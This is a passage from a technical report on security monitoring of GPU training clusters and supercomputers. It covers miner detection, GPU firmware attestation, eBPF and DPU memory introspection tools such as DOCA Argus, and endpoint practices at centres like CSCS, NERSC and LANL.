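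Miners generally depend on a persistent network connection to a mining pool, which sends them work and collects the results. Blocking well-known pools isn't enough, because newer miners use private pools, unusual ports and encryption. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a detection system for Linux cloud machines, instead classifies processes by their system calls and uses eBPF to drop the outgoing packets of any process it flags, so the miner can't earn anything. On a compute node with no route to the internet, a miner also needs a relay, such as a tunnel through a login node, which gives defenders another connection to look for.

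A user who mines cryptocurrency inside an authorised job is harder to catch. The account, the container and the use of the GPU are all legitimate, so the only clues may be an odd network connection and an unusual pattern of GPU activity.

### Altered drivers and firmware

The GPU driver is a kernel module, so an attacker who replaces it already controls the host. Module signing and IMA can catch the replacement as they would any other changed module.

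Firmware is harder to check. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes a research attack that combined code on a small processor inside the GPU with other malicious code to reach any part of the host's memory. Balzarotti and colleagues also mention a demonstration that used altered firmware on a GPU and a network card to take data from the host. Such firmware doesn't need a process that keeps running on the CPU.

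Attestation is the main defence. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation can produce a report of their firmware and settings, signed with a key built into the chip. A verifier compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values, much as Keylime does with a TPM's measurements. The check can run before a job starts, so it should take little time from training.

A GPU can pass this check and then run a miner, because the report doesn't cover the programs that users launch. The report also doesn't reveal unknown flaws in approved firmware. NVIDIA designed the feature mainly for confidential computing, which usually runs in protected virtual machines, so operators of bare-metal nodes need to confirm that it works in their configuration. There seems to be no public test of how well the feature detects altered GPU firmware.

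### Tracing calls to CUDA

An eBPF program can attach to library functions as well as to the operating system kernel. A sensor can therefore record a program's CUDA calls to allocate memory, copy data or launch an operation, even though the launch bypasses the kernel.

*eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) combines such probes with GPU measurements to find performance problems. The probes cover CUDA, Python, PyTorch and NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. A statistical model groups normal measurements into clusters and flags any measurement too far from the nearest cluster. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on two nodes with six A40 GPUs each and deliberately introduced faults.

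The system classified 74% to 76% of measurements correctly when the faults were delays in CUDA, Python or PyTorch, and 85% when they were network faults. In the test most relevant to mining, several processes competed for the same GPUs. Accuracy fell to 65%, and the system found only 60% of the abnormal measurements. Its other scores imply that about four in ten of its alarms were false, and the proportion would be far higher on a real cluster, where unauthorised processes are rare. None of the faults was an attack. Xu and colleagues describe the overhead as low but give no figure.

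In *Auto-instrumentation for GPU performance using eBPF*, Agarwal and Grcevski (2025) presented a similar tool from OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project. The tool records CUDA launches and memory copies and links them to the containers that made them. This could help security teams, who often need to know whose program is using a GPU. Agarwal and Grcevski claim extremely low overhead but, again, give no measurement.

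A rough estimate supports the claim. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) introduces a new type of probe that takes 397 nanoseconds and is 26% faster than the usual probe for libraries, so the usual probe takes about half a microsecond. If a training process makes 10,000 CUDA calls in a step, probing each one adds about 5 milliseconds, though work already in the GPU's queue could hide much of that.

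Evasion is the bigger problem. Xu and colleagues attach their probes to the copies of the CUDA library in the standard locations. A program with its own copy built in would never call the probed functions, and Vasiliadis and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that malware could include CUDA this way. Yan and colleagues bypassed CUDA by writing commands straight into the GPU's queue, although they used their modified driver to find the queue. Call tracing is therefore better for finding careless users than for catching someone who expects it.

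Monitoring code can also run on the GPU itself. *gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) inserts small, checked programs into GPU operations before they run. Three of its monitoring tools slowed a language model on one older GPU by 3%, 8% and 14%, compared with 85% to 93% for versions built with NVBit, an existing NVIDIA tool. On a training cluster of 8,192 GPUs, even a 3% slowdown is equivalent to losing 246 GPUs. Hooks in the kernel driver added less than 0.2% overhead with no policy attached, but they record how the driver manages memory and schedules work, which reveals little about the purpose of a calculation.

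### Utilisation, power and performance counters

NVIDIA's standard tools report how busy a GPU is, how much memory each process uses, and the GPU's power draw and temperature. Reading these every few seconds adds very little overhead and quickly reveals a GPU that is under heavy load when the scheduler lists no job.

The counters are less useful while a job is running. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) proposes detecting miners by how much GPU usage varies, along with other measurements, and presents a Windows prototype. Miners tend to use a GPU steadily, but many training jobs also look steady, especially because common tools count waiting in a collective as activity. Power draw may separate the two better, since a waiting GPU usually draws less power.

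More detailed counters record events such as instructions executed and reads from memory. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared these readings with recordings of the same program running normally. They tested four kinds of attack, including one that made a neural network skip a layer and one that tried to corrupt GPU memory by accessing it rapidly and repeatedly. On average, they detected 95% to 100% of attacks, with false alarms in 2% to 9% of normal runs. The highest false alarm rate was a quarter of normal runs, for a sorting program that ran too quickly for the counters to take many readings.

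At the 2% false-alarm rate, checking each of 8,192 GPUs once an hour would produce about 164 false alarms an hour. The method also needs a trusted recording of every program and extra marker code in each one, which is impractical for code that changes often. The software can read counters only for work in the monitor's GPU session, so it can't directly profile someone else's program. Administrators often disable access to these counters because they can leak information about other users' work.

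Almusaddar and colleagues report an average slowdown of 4.6% for a version with extra circuits that they propose adding to future GPUs. They note that the software version also slows programs, but they don't give an average.

### Searching memory after an intrusion

Memory forensics means copying a machine's memory and searching it for traces of an intruder. Bowen and colleagues developed tools that find the NVIDIA driver's records in a copy of host memory. In a test on the open-source driver, their tool found all 171 types of record they were looking for, with 19 false matches.

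One of these records could be especially useful because it lists the processes that have used the GPU and when each started and ended. But the closed-source driver keeps this history only if an administrator has switched it on, and the open-source driver didn't allow it at all in the version studied (525). Operators should check whether newer releases still have this limit.

Copying the GPU's own memory is harder. Bowen and colleagues found that existing tools ran as ordinary programs and could change the evidence while collecting it. NVIDIA once wrote a patch that avoided this, but only for one old driver version. GPU memory can hold useful evidence, though. The dissertation on GPU forensics describes recovering enough of recently played video frames to tell what someone had been watching.

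Copying the 2.3 TB of GPU memory in a DGX B300 would take almost four minutes at an assumed 10 GB per second, and the training job would have to stop so that the contents didn't change. The copy would probably contain model weights, so investigators would have to protect it as carefully as a checkpoint.

### Traffic between GPUs

Host network sensors usually attach to system calls or to the kernel's network code, where they can record connections and drop packets. Traffic between GPUs mostly bypasses both. Within a node, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection that lets one GPU read or write another's memory. The data never reaches a network card, and the kernel has no packets to inspect.

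RDMA transfers between nodes resemble GPU launches, because the operating system kernel helps set them up but doesn't take part in the transfers. CryptoGuard's response wouldn't stop these transfers, because it drops only TCP packets.

A sensor can still record some of the preparation for a transfer. NCCL normally uses ordinary network connections to set up communication between the processes in a job, and eBPF can observe the system calls that register memory. Probes on NCCL, like those in eACGM, can also record the size and duration of each transfer, but a malicious program could avoid them by using RDMA without NCCL. Byte counters on the network cards and NVLink cover all the traffic, so they can show that one node is sending far more than the others in its job, but not which data it sent.

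*The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (2026) proposes placing eBPF hooks in the GPU, its driver, the network card and certain switches, all under a single policy. This would cover many of the points that host sensors miss. The design is meant for managing how the hardware shares work and data, so a security tool based on it would need its own tests. Sensors on a DPU also have limits, especially where GPU traffic uses separate network cards.

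These blind spots help an intruder most inside the cluster, where the intruder could copy a model between nodes without a host sensor recording the transfer. To get the model out of the building, they would normally have to send it through a storage, management or login network, where firewalls and ordinary sensors can monitor it.

### How likely is an attack through the GPU?

Someone who wants to steal a model usually has easier options than hiding code on the GPU, such as copying a checkpoint or, with root, reading the training process's memory. The 2015 techniques that removed the host process also required root, so they mainly help an attacker stay hidden after breaking in. A state-backed team that expects investigators to search host memory might find them worthwhile, but most intruders probably wouldn't.

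Unauthorised mining is much more likely, because it earns money and needs no special access. It is hard to hide on a GPU in a synchronised job, because slowing that GPU can slow the whole job. Operators might still blame the slowdown on the hardware, since GPUs of the same model differ in speed. Idle nodes and small jobs are safer targets for a miner.

One of the easiest checks, and the most useful, is for an agent to list the processes that have opened the GPU's device file and compare them with the scheduler's record of the job. A program normally has to open this file before it can use the GPU. An extra process may be a miner or a forgotten test. If a GPU is busy but no process has its device file open, the cause could be a driver fault or the kind of hidden program that Balzarotti and colleagues created, and staff should copy the node's memory before rebooting it.

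## Can monitoring move from the host to the network card?

Some monitoring can move to the network card. Software on a DPU can read the host's memory without using the host's CPU, so it can list the host's processes even after an intruder has stopped the security agent. This technique, called memory introspection, suits bare-metal nodes because it needs no hypervisor. However, the card only samples the host's memory, so it can miss whatever happens between samples.

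### Rebuilding the process list from raw memory

Host memory reaches the card as plain bytes. To turn them into a list of processes, the software on the card goes through roughly these steps:

1. It loads a profile of the host's kernel, which gives the addresses of important variables and the position of each field in the kernel's data structures.
2. It reads the first process record, which Linux keeps in a variable called init_task. The read uses direct memory access (DMA) over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the node's cards.
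3. It extracts the process's number and user account, then follows a pointer to the next record.
4. It repeats this until a pointer leads back to init_task, because the list is circular.
5. It compares the result with what should be running. For example, it might raise an alert for a program that isn't in the job's container image, or for an ordinary user's process that now has root privileges.

The kernel's pointers are virtual addresses, but the card needs physical ones. For much of the kernel's memory the two differ by a constant, so the conversion is a subtraction. For the rest, the software has to look up each address in the kernel's page tables, as the CPU does.

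The walk is also slow for the amount of data it reads, because the card can't request the next record until it has read the pointer in the current one. With 2,000 processes and an assumed 1.5 microseconds per read, one pass takes 3 milliseconds.

### From Copilot to BlueGuard

Petroni, Fraser and colleagues built an early monitor of this kind in 2004, a small computer on a card inside a desktop PC, and described it in *Copilot*. While the PC was believed to be clean, Copilot recorded hashes of the kernel's code, the code of loaded modules and the system call table. It recalculated the hashes every 30 seconds and reported any differences to a laptop over a dedicated cable, so the host couldn't block the reports.

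The team installed 12 publicly known rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder, often by altering the kernel. Copilot detected each within 30 seconds. Ten of the 12 had replaced entries in the system call table, a lasting change in one of the places Copilot checked. The prototype didn't check the process list, which changes too quickly for a simple comparison of hashes.

*Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) replaces the special card with equipment that some data centres already own. In the paper's system, RDMI, an RDMA network card fetches pieces of the server's memory, and a programmable switch at the top of the rack determines what to fetch next. An administrator describes each check in a short query, such as a three-line one that lists every process.

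RDMI's 11 queries detected all six rootkits in the test, including two that the researchers had written. One of the others, Adore-ng, gave a chosen process root privileges and hid files and network connections. One query detected it by finding the process with the wrong privileges, and two did so by finding kernel function pointers that led outside the kernel's own code.

RDMI listed the processes in 2.7 milliseconds, and its queries ranged from 0.016 to 150 milliseconds. They ran 9 to 58 times faster than in LibVMI, a tool that does similar work from a hypervisor. This speed helped RDMI catch the changes when a rootkit repeatedly altered a process's privileges and then restored them. Above 50 changes a second, LibVMI caught only about 20% of them, while RDMI caught all of them even at 200 a second.

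RDMI assumes that the host starts in a clean state, because the setup at boot gives the switch access to all of the host's memory. An intruder who later gains root can try to cut the connection or forge the replies. In tests, the switch raised an alarm for both attacks.

*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole monitor on one card, an NVIDIA BlueField-2 DPU. It adds "delta introspection", a technique for detecting changes in the host's state sooner. BlueGuard detected threats 4.3 times faster than earlier work and could monitor tens of virtual machines at once. Eight of its nine authors work at NVIDIA, which sells the card.

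BlueGuard can also cut an infected machine off from the network. On a DGX B300, though, an intruder could still use the separate cards that connect the GPUs to other nodes.

### What DOCA Argus checks

DOCA Argus is NVIDIA's introspection service for BlueField cards, and security companies can feed its output into their products. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* distinguishes events, such as a new process or network connection, from alerts, which call for investigation. Many alerts come from comparing a container with its original image. Argus checks the hashes of programs and libraries, and whether each program started from the expected folder with the expected arguments.

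Legitimate jobs could set off several of these alerts. The table gives some examples, with harmless causes that seem likely on a training node.

| Argus alert | Severity | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign binary executed | High | A user runs a program from shared storage |
| Foreign library loaded | High | An AI framework compiles a library during the job |
| Executable permissions added | Medium | A compiler prepares new code in memory |
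| TCP connection with excessive data | Low | A job copies a dataset from another server |
| Long-lasting TCP connection | Low | A month-long job keeps a control connection open |
| Hidden process | High | Few, apart from a faulty reading |
| Reverse shell | High | An unusual remote debugging tool |

The last two are probably the most useful on a cluster where users bring their own code. The network alerts cover TCP, so a copy of the model sent over RDMA wouldn't trigger them.

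NVIDIA also offers App Shield, a programming library for this kind of monitoring. The *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes an example program that hashes the unwritable memory pages of a process and its libraries, then rechecks them at regular intervals. This could catch an intruder who alters the GPU communication library only in memory, a change that measured boot and IMA miss. It wouldn't catch altered Python code, which the interpreter keeps in writable memory.

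Argus runs in a privileged container on the card so that it can read all of the host's memory. It normally identifies the host's kernel and chooses a profile automatically. If that fails, an administrator has to download the kernel's debugging information, generate the profile and copy it to the card, and repeat this after each kernel update. Argus reports an error if no profile matches. A new kernel can therefore stop Argus from working, as it can an ordinary agent, but Argus has no module in the host's kernel that could crash the host.

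Monitoring from the card also depends on the host's processor and memory layout. NVIDIA had to add support for five-level paging, a page-table format for very large address spaces, according to its *Changes and New Features*. Early versions of Argus supported only x86 hosts. NVIDIA then added beta support for its Arm-based Grace systems and later dropped the beta label.

The newest version listed on NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* catalogue page is 1.5.0, dated 7 September 2026. Operators can now give different containers separate manifests of approved software, which should help on clusters that run many kinds of job.

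Bare-metal hosts may also need a change to their IOMMU, the hardware that controls which parts of memory each device can reach. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a deployment guide for version 1.4.0, gives operators the choice of turning the IOMMU off or using passthrough mode, in which devices reach physical memory directly. Either setting removes a barrier that could otherwise contain a network card or GPU with malicious firmware. Operators who already use one of these settings for performance lose no further protection, but others have to weigh the monitoring against that loss.

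On a stateless node, Argus has an advantage over a host agent because the card can keep running while the host reboots. The records on the card survive even if an intruder restarts the host to destroy evidence. The card also keeps its own identity, so the host doesn't have to enrol again after each boot.

Installing Argus can still interrupt work. NVIDIA's sample deployment drains the node (moves its jobs elsewhere) before updating the card's operating system. Operators would therefore want to install it between training runs.

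### Blocking file access with DOCA Vault

Argus detects problems but doesn't block them. DOCA Vault, which NVIDIA described in a 2026 blog post, can refuse access to files. It uses another NVIDIA service, SNAP, which makes networked storage appear to the host as a local device. Every request to that storage then passes through the card.

Suppose only the training program may read the checkpoint directory, and an intruder tries to copy a checkpoint with an ordinary copy command. The host sends the request to the card. Vault uses information from Argus to identify the process behind the request, and refuses because that process isn't the training program. Unlike an alert, the refusal comes before the intruder gets the file.

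NVIDIA's post overstates the protection these policies give when it says that attackers who compromise the host still can't bypass them. Vault runs outside the host, but the information about which process made a request comes from the host's memory. An intruder who controls the kernel might make the copy command look like the training program, or take the data from the training program itself. Linux also keeps recently read files in memory, and the intruder could read those copies without sending the card a new request.

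Vault also protects only storage accessed through the DPU. If a Lustre client on the host reaches the same files through another network card, it bypasses Vault. Moving all storage behind the DPU would close this gap and might remove the need for a special file system client in the host's kernel. But a mistake in the policy could then stop a job from saving its checkpoints.

NVIDIA describes Vault as running on BlueField-4, the card in its Vera Rubin systems, so owners of a DGX B300 with BlueField-3 may not be able to use it. The post gives a top speed of 800 gigabits per second for enforcing policies, but no measurements of the delay per file or the effect on a training job.

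### Processes that run between scans

An eBPF sensor runs when a process starts. A card has to find the process while it is still there. If scans are instantaneous and *T* seconds apart, a process that runs for *L* seconds is present during a scan with probability

*L* / *T*

as long as *L* is shorter than *T*. A 50-millisecond process therefore has a 5% chance of detection when the card scans once a second. Scanning every 100 milliseconds raises the chance to 50%.

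Scans are more likely to catch an intruder who repeats a command. At one scan a second, an intruder who runs the same command 14 times has about a 51% chance of appearing in at least one scan, if each run is independent. On a 60-node cluster, an intruder who runs it once on every node has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one scan. An intruder who runs only one short command on one node will usually escape detection.

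How much this matters depends on the attack. An intruder who copies a 204 GB checkpoint at 2 GB per second would appear in about 100 scans. A cryptocurrency miner or a rootkit runs even longer. An eBPF sensor is much better at catching an intruder who adds a key for later logins, which might take only a few milliseconds.

NVIDIA lets administrators set the delay between Argus scans in milliseconds, seconds or minutes. The time from the start of one scan to the start of the next is longer than this delay, because each scan also takes time. If a scan takes 200 milliseconds and the delay is one second, the chance of catching the 50-millisecond process is about 4.2%, rather than 5%.

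Some information also takes much longer to collect. *Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs* describes a monitor that Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues at the University of South Carolina built with App Shield. It could list processes and kernel modules quickly enough to do so often, but listing open files and libraries was too slow for continuous monitoring because the software had to go through every process separately. The researchers ran the slow checks in the background so that the quick ones could continue. They haven't yet tried the monitor on real malware.

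Slow checks can still be useful on a training node. For example, scanning open files every few minutes is often enough to compare the processes using a GPU with the scheduler's records.

An intruder who knows the schedule could undo any changes just before each scan. Petroni and colleagues suggested randomizing the intervals, which adds no overhead and makes this evasion much harder to do reliably.

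### Reading memory while the host changes it

Kernel code uses locks to prevent changes to a list while reading it, but the card can't take these locks. If processes start or end 100 times a second, a 3-millisecond walk through the list has about a 26% chance of overlapping with at least one change. During a job launch with 2,000 changes a second, each walk would overlap with about six changes on average.

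Most of these changes do no harm, and the card misses a new process only until the next scan. Occasionally, the kernel may remove a record just as the card reads it. The pointer in that record could then lead to memory that the kernel has reused, and the software has to recognise that the data is invalid and start again.

Inconsistent reads could also cause false alarms. A monitor can find a hidden process by comparing two of the kernel's process lists, because a rootkit may remove its process from only one of them. A harmless process that starts between the two reads would also appear in only one list. Repeating the comparison before raising an alert would remove most of these errors.

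Monitoring can work better with a hypervisor. *Inside Out* (2026) describes GOODKIT, which takes the guest kernel's locks into account when it reads memory and avoids the long pauses that LibVMI needs. But GOODKIT runs beside the hypervisor, and a bare-metal node doesn't have one.

Liu and colleagues list further limits of reading memory from outside. The newest data may still be in the CPU's cache, although x86 servers normally keep device reads consistent with the cache. More seriously, the card can't read the CPU's registers. One of these registers determines which page tables the CPU uses, so an advanced intruder could switch the CPU to altered tables and leave the originals in memory for the card to read. If the IOMMU is translating addresses, the intruder might also redirect the card's reads to false data.

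In its blog post, NVIDIA calls host memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity". That memory is better evidence than the output of a compromised agent, but an intruder who controls the kernel can also write to it, for example to rename a process or change its recorded arguments. Hiding every trace consistently would be difficult, which is probably why these monitors catch real rootkits.

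GPU memory is another gap. Argus reads the host kernel's data structures, and version 1.5.0 added key GPU metrics that it collects without a host agent. However, none of the alerts in NVIDIA's guide covers the contents of GPU memory.

### "Zero overhead" and "1,000x faster"

NVIDIA calls Argus a "zero-overhead" design. The label is reasonable if it refers only to the host's CPU, because the analysis runs on the card. But the card's reads still use the PCIe link and the host's memory, and older systems show that this can slow other work.

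Copilot reduced a web server's throughput by 0.84% when scanning every 30 seconds, 3.8% when scanning every five seconds and 13.5% when scanning continuously. RDMI also used none of the host's CPU time, but it reduced the throughput of a database and a web server by 0.1% to 5.6%. LibVMI reduced it by 20% to 60% in the same network tests.

A modern node should lose less performance to scanning than Copilot's desktop PC, whose cards shared one slow bus. If the card reads a 10 KB record for each of 2,000 processes, a scan moves 20 MB. One scan per second would use about 0.03% of the card's PCIe bandwidth, assuming the link carries 60 GB per second. Continuous scanning, at 3 milliseconds per scan, would use about 11%.

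On a DGX B300, that link also carries storage traffic, so frequent scans are more likely to slow data loading and checkpoints than communication between GPUs. Argus also needs some of the card's memory and processor time, which the card's network and storage services may need too. A BlueField-3 has 32 GB of memory and an Arm processor, according to *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026).

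Introspection should still disturb a synchronized job less than a busy host agent does, because memory contention causes only very brief delays, which the GPU's queue of work can usually absorb. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how Argus affects step times in multi-node training, but operators could test it like any other agent, by comparing step times with it on and off.

When NVIDIA claims that detection is "up to 1,000x faster", it is comparing Argus with "software-only agentless approaches", and its post names no product, test or data. Some agentless tools examine snapshots of a machine at long intervals. A card that scanned once a second would check about 1,000 times as often as a tool that took a snapshot every 17 minutes. That would be a real advantage over the snapshot tool, but it would not show how Argus compares with an agent on the host.

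The eBPF tools in Syairozi and Arizal's test detected attacks within a second or two on average. If a card scans once a second, a new process runs for half a second on average before the card can find it, so the card can't be 1,000 times faster than these tools. The published research also reports much smaller gains over other introspection systems: 4.3 times for BlueGuard and at most 58 times for RDMI.

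### Trusting the card

NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* page says the service "remains invisible to attackers", even on a compromised host. An intruder may be unable to tell whether Argus is running, but can easily find the BlueField card in the host's list of devices. The IOMMU setting is another hint. A skilled intruder would probably assume that the card is monitoring the host and might try to attack it too.

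A DPU is a second computer, and its operator has to trust all of its software. NVIDIA lists a boot loader, UEFI firmware, drivers, and separate firmware for the card's management controller and security chip. Linux and the Argus container run on top of these. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* (Lyakhov and Michael, 2026) showed that attackers can compromise the card itself.

A compromised card could report that the host is clean while an intruder copies the host's data. The access that lets Argus find a rootkit would also let the intruder read passwords, training code and any model weights in the host's memory. Reloading the host's system image wouldn't remove the intruder from the card. As with a host agent, one flaw could affect every node in the cluster.

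Operators can reduce this risk by treating the cards as critical servers: managing them over a separate network, installing as little other software on them as possible and updating a few at a time. Root access on the host shouldn't give control of the card. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a bare-metal deployment with BlueField-3 in "zero-trust" mode, which is meant to prevent this.

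Operators can also use attestation to check the card's firmware. The DOCA release that accompanies Argus 1.5.0 lets the host request a signed report from a BlueField-3 over PCIe. A compromised host could block the report but couldn't forge the signature, so a separate server should verify the report and treat a missing one as a failure.

If a node already has a DPU, the operator can also run a small agent on the host and compare the process lists from the two. A process that repeatedly appears in the card's list but not in the agent's is a strong sign of a rootkit. To stay hidden, the intruder would have to falsify both lists in the same way.

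## What do supercomputing centres, GPU clouds and AI laboratories run on compute nodes?

Supercomputing centres commonly run full security agents on login nodes and much lighter monitoring on compute nodes, which they isolate from outside networks. Wilson described this as a standard solution, and noted that a US defence representative had called the lightly monitored part "the soft underbelly of a supercomputer". On a rented bare-metal node, the customer usually has to decide which security software to run.

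### NIST's four zones

In their NIST guide, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones:

- The access zone contains the login nodes, data transfer nodes and web portals. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
- The management zone contains the scheduler, the system images and the logs. Only administrators may log in there.
- The computing zone contains the compute nodes.
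- The data storage zone contains the shared file systems.

They also recommend several physically separate networks. For example, the management controllers sit on a network that only administrators can reach, so an ordinary user's job shouldn't be able to send them commands.

General security tools suit the access zone because its nodes work much like company servers. The data transfer nodes are a partial exception, because operators often avoid putting an ordinary firewall in front of them in case it slows large transfers. An attacker could use the same fast route to steal a checkpoint containing a model's weights.

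NIST followed the guide with an overlay, which adapts a general list of security controls to one kind of system. The final version, published in May 2026, adjusts 60 controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The table covers four that affect endpoint security, as worded in the public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025). The final wording may differ.

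| Control | Guidance in the 2025 draft | Likely effect on a compute node |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code protection (SI-3) | Operators may need to adapt it by zone if it hurts performance or the system's mission. Real-time process scanning works best. | Operators can justify a lighter sensor, or file scanning only elsewhere |
| System monitoring (SI-4) | Large data flows can overwhelm ordinary network monitoring tools. Internal networks may need special treatment. | Traffic between GPUs may go uninspected |
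| Integrity (SI-7) | The control covers system software and firmware, but not software that users install. | A malicious package in a user's own environment falls outside the check |
| Vulnerability scanning (RA-5) | Scanning one of several identical nodes may be enough, as may scanning one copy of a diskless image. | Most nodes avoid the scan, but a node that has changed may go unnoticed |

The draft doesn't exempt compute nodes from malicious code protection. It favours real-time process scanning, which is closer to EDR than to traditional file scanning.

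For logging, by contrast, the draft recommends collecting the most detail from the management zone, then the access zone, and giving storage and compute nodes a lower priority. This is a sensible way to limit log volume, because a thousand nodes in one job may record nearly the same events. But an operator who runs short of log storage would probably cut the compute nodes' records first, and those may be the only evidence of an attack that begins inside a job.

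The draft also relies partly on users' own computers to scan data before it reaches the cluster. Those scans don't cover packages that users download straight to a login node.

### Scanning one node of each type

Walker, Dessouky and Stradling (2025), in *Pragmatic Security Audits*, sample a new supercomputer for an unnamed customer by scanning one node of each type for known vulnerabilities, weak settings and open ports. They run three scans on each of 12 node types in three environments, for a total of 108 scans. The scans for one node take about 15 minutes, and scans of different node types can run at the same time.

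Each finding gets a threat score, which is the average of its impact, exploitability and exposure, each rated from 1 to 10. In one example, a flaw on a login node scores 3, 8 and 9, which averages 6.67. A flaw on a compute node scores 4, 7 and 5, which averages 5.33, so the operator would fix the login node first.

That order depends heavily on the impact score. On clusters where root on one compute node amounts to root everywhere, an impact of 4 looks too low for a flaw that gives root. Raising it to 9 would bring the compute node's score to 7, ahead of the login node's.

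### Agents on login nodes at CSCS

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) chose an "agent-light" approach for its Alps system because it wants little or no jitter on compute nodes, according to *Operationalizing Security in Dynamic HPC Infrastructures (Lessons from CSCS Alps)* (Basso, 2026). Alps is divided into "vClusters", separate clusters that serve different groups of users on shared bare-metal hardware and a shared network.

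When CSCS creates a vCluster, an automated security module installs two agents. The open-source Wazuh agent checks for password guessing, changed files and unusual processes, and Tenable's agent checks for known vulnerabilities. In April 2026 the module covered about 11 vClusters and 30 login nodes. In Basso's example of a vCluster, the login node gets the security module, while the compute nodes get the scheduler's service and a program that validates the node.

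Basso reports that Wazuh uses about 1% to 2% of the CPU. That is easy to accept on a login node, but we can infer little from it about the effect on a synchronized job.

CSCS used to run the same system image on all its nodes, with a firewall and intrusion detection at a single boundary. Now each vCluster has its own software, users and vulnerabilities. A detection rule that works well on one may produce false alarms on another, so CSCS tunes the rules for each vCluster. It also plans to add eBPF to the security module and combine the module's alerts with data from storage and the network.

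### From auditd to a single eBPF hook

CSCS has also tested a narrow security control that could run on compute nodes. *DenyRoot* (Holanda Rusu, 2026) first explains why auditd slows scientific programs, especially at scale. Processor cores compete for locks when they record events, and sending the logs can interfere with a job's network traffic. If the audit buffer fills up, the kernel can also make a program wait until auditd catches up, whereas an eBPF ring buffer would drop events.

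Monitoring system calls with eBPF also added too much overhead. Holanda Rusu reports a slowdown of up to 11% in preliminary results but doesn't describe the workload. This is well above the median in the studies that Kostopoulos and colleagues reviewed, though within the range they found for sensors on busy kernel paths.

DenyRoot avoids most of this work by hooking the point where the kernel prepares a process's credentials, which record its user and group. When a user on a compute node runs sudo to become root, DenyRoot checks whether the user or group is on an approved list and whether the request comes from an approved program. If either check fails, the kernel blocks the change and sudo stops with an error. The same checks prevent someone from switching to another user's account.

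A separate process can respond further by killing the user's processes or blocking new logins. Operators who don't want to risk a job can run DenyRoot in a mode that only monitors.

Holanda Rusu tested DenyRoot with GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, on one to eight nodes. On eight GPU nodes, the program simulated 29.062 nanoseconds of molecular motion per day without DenyRoot and 29.067 with it. This 0.02% increase is almost certainly noise. Three other GROMACS tests gave similar results, and Holanda Rusu puts the overhead below 0.25%.

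This experiment, unlike Wilson's, included a job spread over several GPU nodes, so it is fairly good evidence that a simple hook that runs rarely needn't slow such a job. Neither experiment can show how a full EDR agent would perform, or how much a larger job would amplify any delay.

### Recorded sessions at NERSC

The US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) says that all its systems use a modified version of SSH, the standard program for remote logins. This version records most of a user's keystrokes and everything the system displays in reply. Zeek, an open-source intrusion detection system, then searches the recordings for hostile behaviour.

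NERSC calls credential theft its greatest security threat, and this method suits it well. An intruder with a valid password looks legitimate at login but may type commands that the real user never would. If staff confirm a break-in, the recording also shows what the intruder did. Recording reduces users' privacy, however. It can capture passwords, and NERSC advises users not to connect to other institutions through its systems.

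This policy has a long history. Two NERSC staff said in a presentation (Mellander and Campbell, 2011) that the centre had no firewall in front of its largest machines because one would be too restrictive at high bandwidth. Staff assumed that attackers would obtain users' credentials and concentrated on responding quickly.

Session recording can miss activity on compute nodes, because a batch job can run for days without anyone typing. Campbell later proposed combining the SSH recordings with auditd to cover host activity that generates no network traffic.

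### Logs at Livermore and Los Alamos

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sends logs from individual cluster nodes to central servers. *Monitoring HPC Security at LLNL* (Lee, 2024) describes the log-search products Splunk and Elastic. The Elastic servers have about 2 petabytes of disk space. One search covering about ten weeks, run to investigate an auditd problem, took 42 seconds. Central logs are particularly useful for stateless nodes because the logs survive a reboot. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had also moved at least partly from Splunk to Elastic, according to Lee.

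Elastic sells an endpoint product, Elastic Defend, but Lee listed it only as something to explore. Unlike the baseline for ordinary Red Hat servers, Livermore's security baseline for TOSS, its cluster operating system, doesn't require a list of approved software, because people use TOSS to develop their own software. It also permits 256 simultaneous sessions instead of 10.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) manages its supercomputers' security with Splunk and a vulnerability scanner (Shrader, 2024, *Managing HPC Security at LANL using Splunk and Nessus*). It has also developed *panhandle*, an eBPF sensor that records user activity on clusters. The sensor is meant to have minimal performance impact, but that is a stated aim rather than a measured result.

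Interest in such sensors seems to be growing. *HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025) summarises a meeting of about 60 people who work on the security of US government supercomputers. They discussed Panhandle and another eBPF tool, Lintap, as sources of detailed host events. They also noted that auditd's overhead depends on the workload and rule order, which may partly explain why centres disagree about whether it is usable.

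### A sensor on copied traffic

A network sensor can analyse a copy of the cluster's traffic without using the nodes' processing power. *Cray EX40 Cluster Network Intrusion Detection System* (Wild, McGee and Areba, 2023) describes a three-month test of this at Los Alamos. A switch sent a copy of the traffic entering and leaving a Cray supercomputer to a separate server, which ran Zeek and Suricata, another open-source detection program.

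The sensor detected a lot of odd behaviour, mostly caused by configuration mistakes. Domain name lookups made up about 35% of the captured traffic, and 97% of them were abnormal. A single node caused most of the abnormal lookups by trying to look up components that didn't exist, about 40,000 times an hour. In another case, one source failed to log in 1,610 times in 14 hours. The researchers traced all such failures to badly configured programs on users' machines, although the pattern looked like password guessing.

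These results show that a sensor at the boundary can detect unusual patterns, although staff may have to explain many harmless ones. They don't show how well the sensor would catch a careful intruder, such as someone who logs in with a stolen password on the first attempt and so causes no failed logins.

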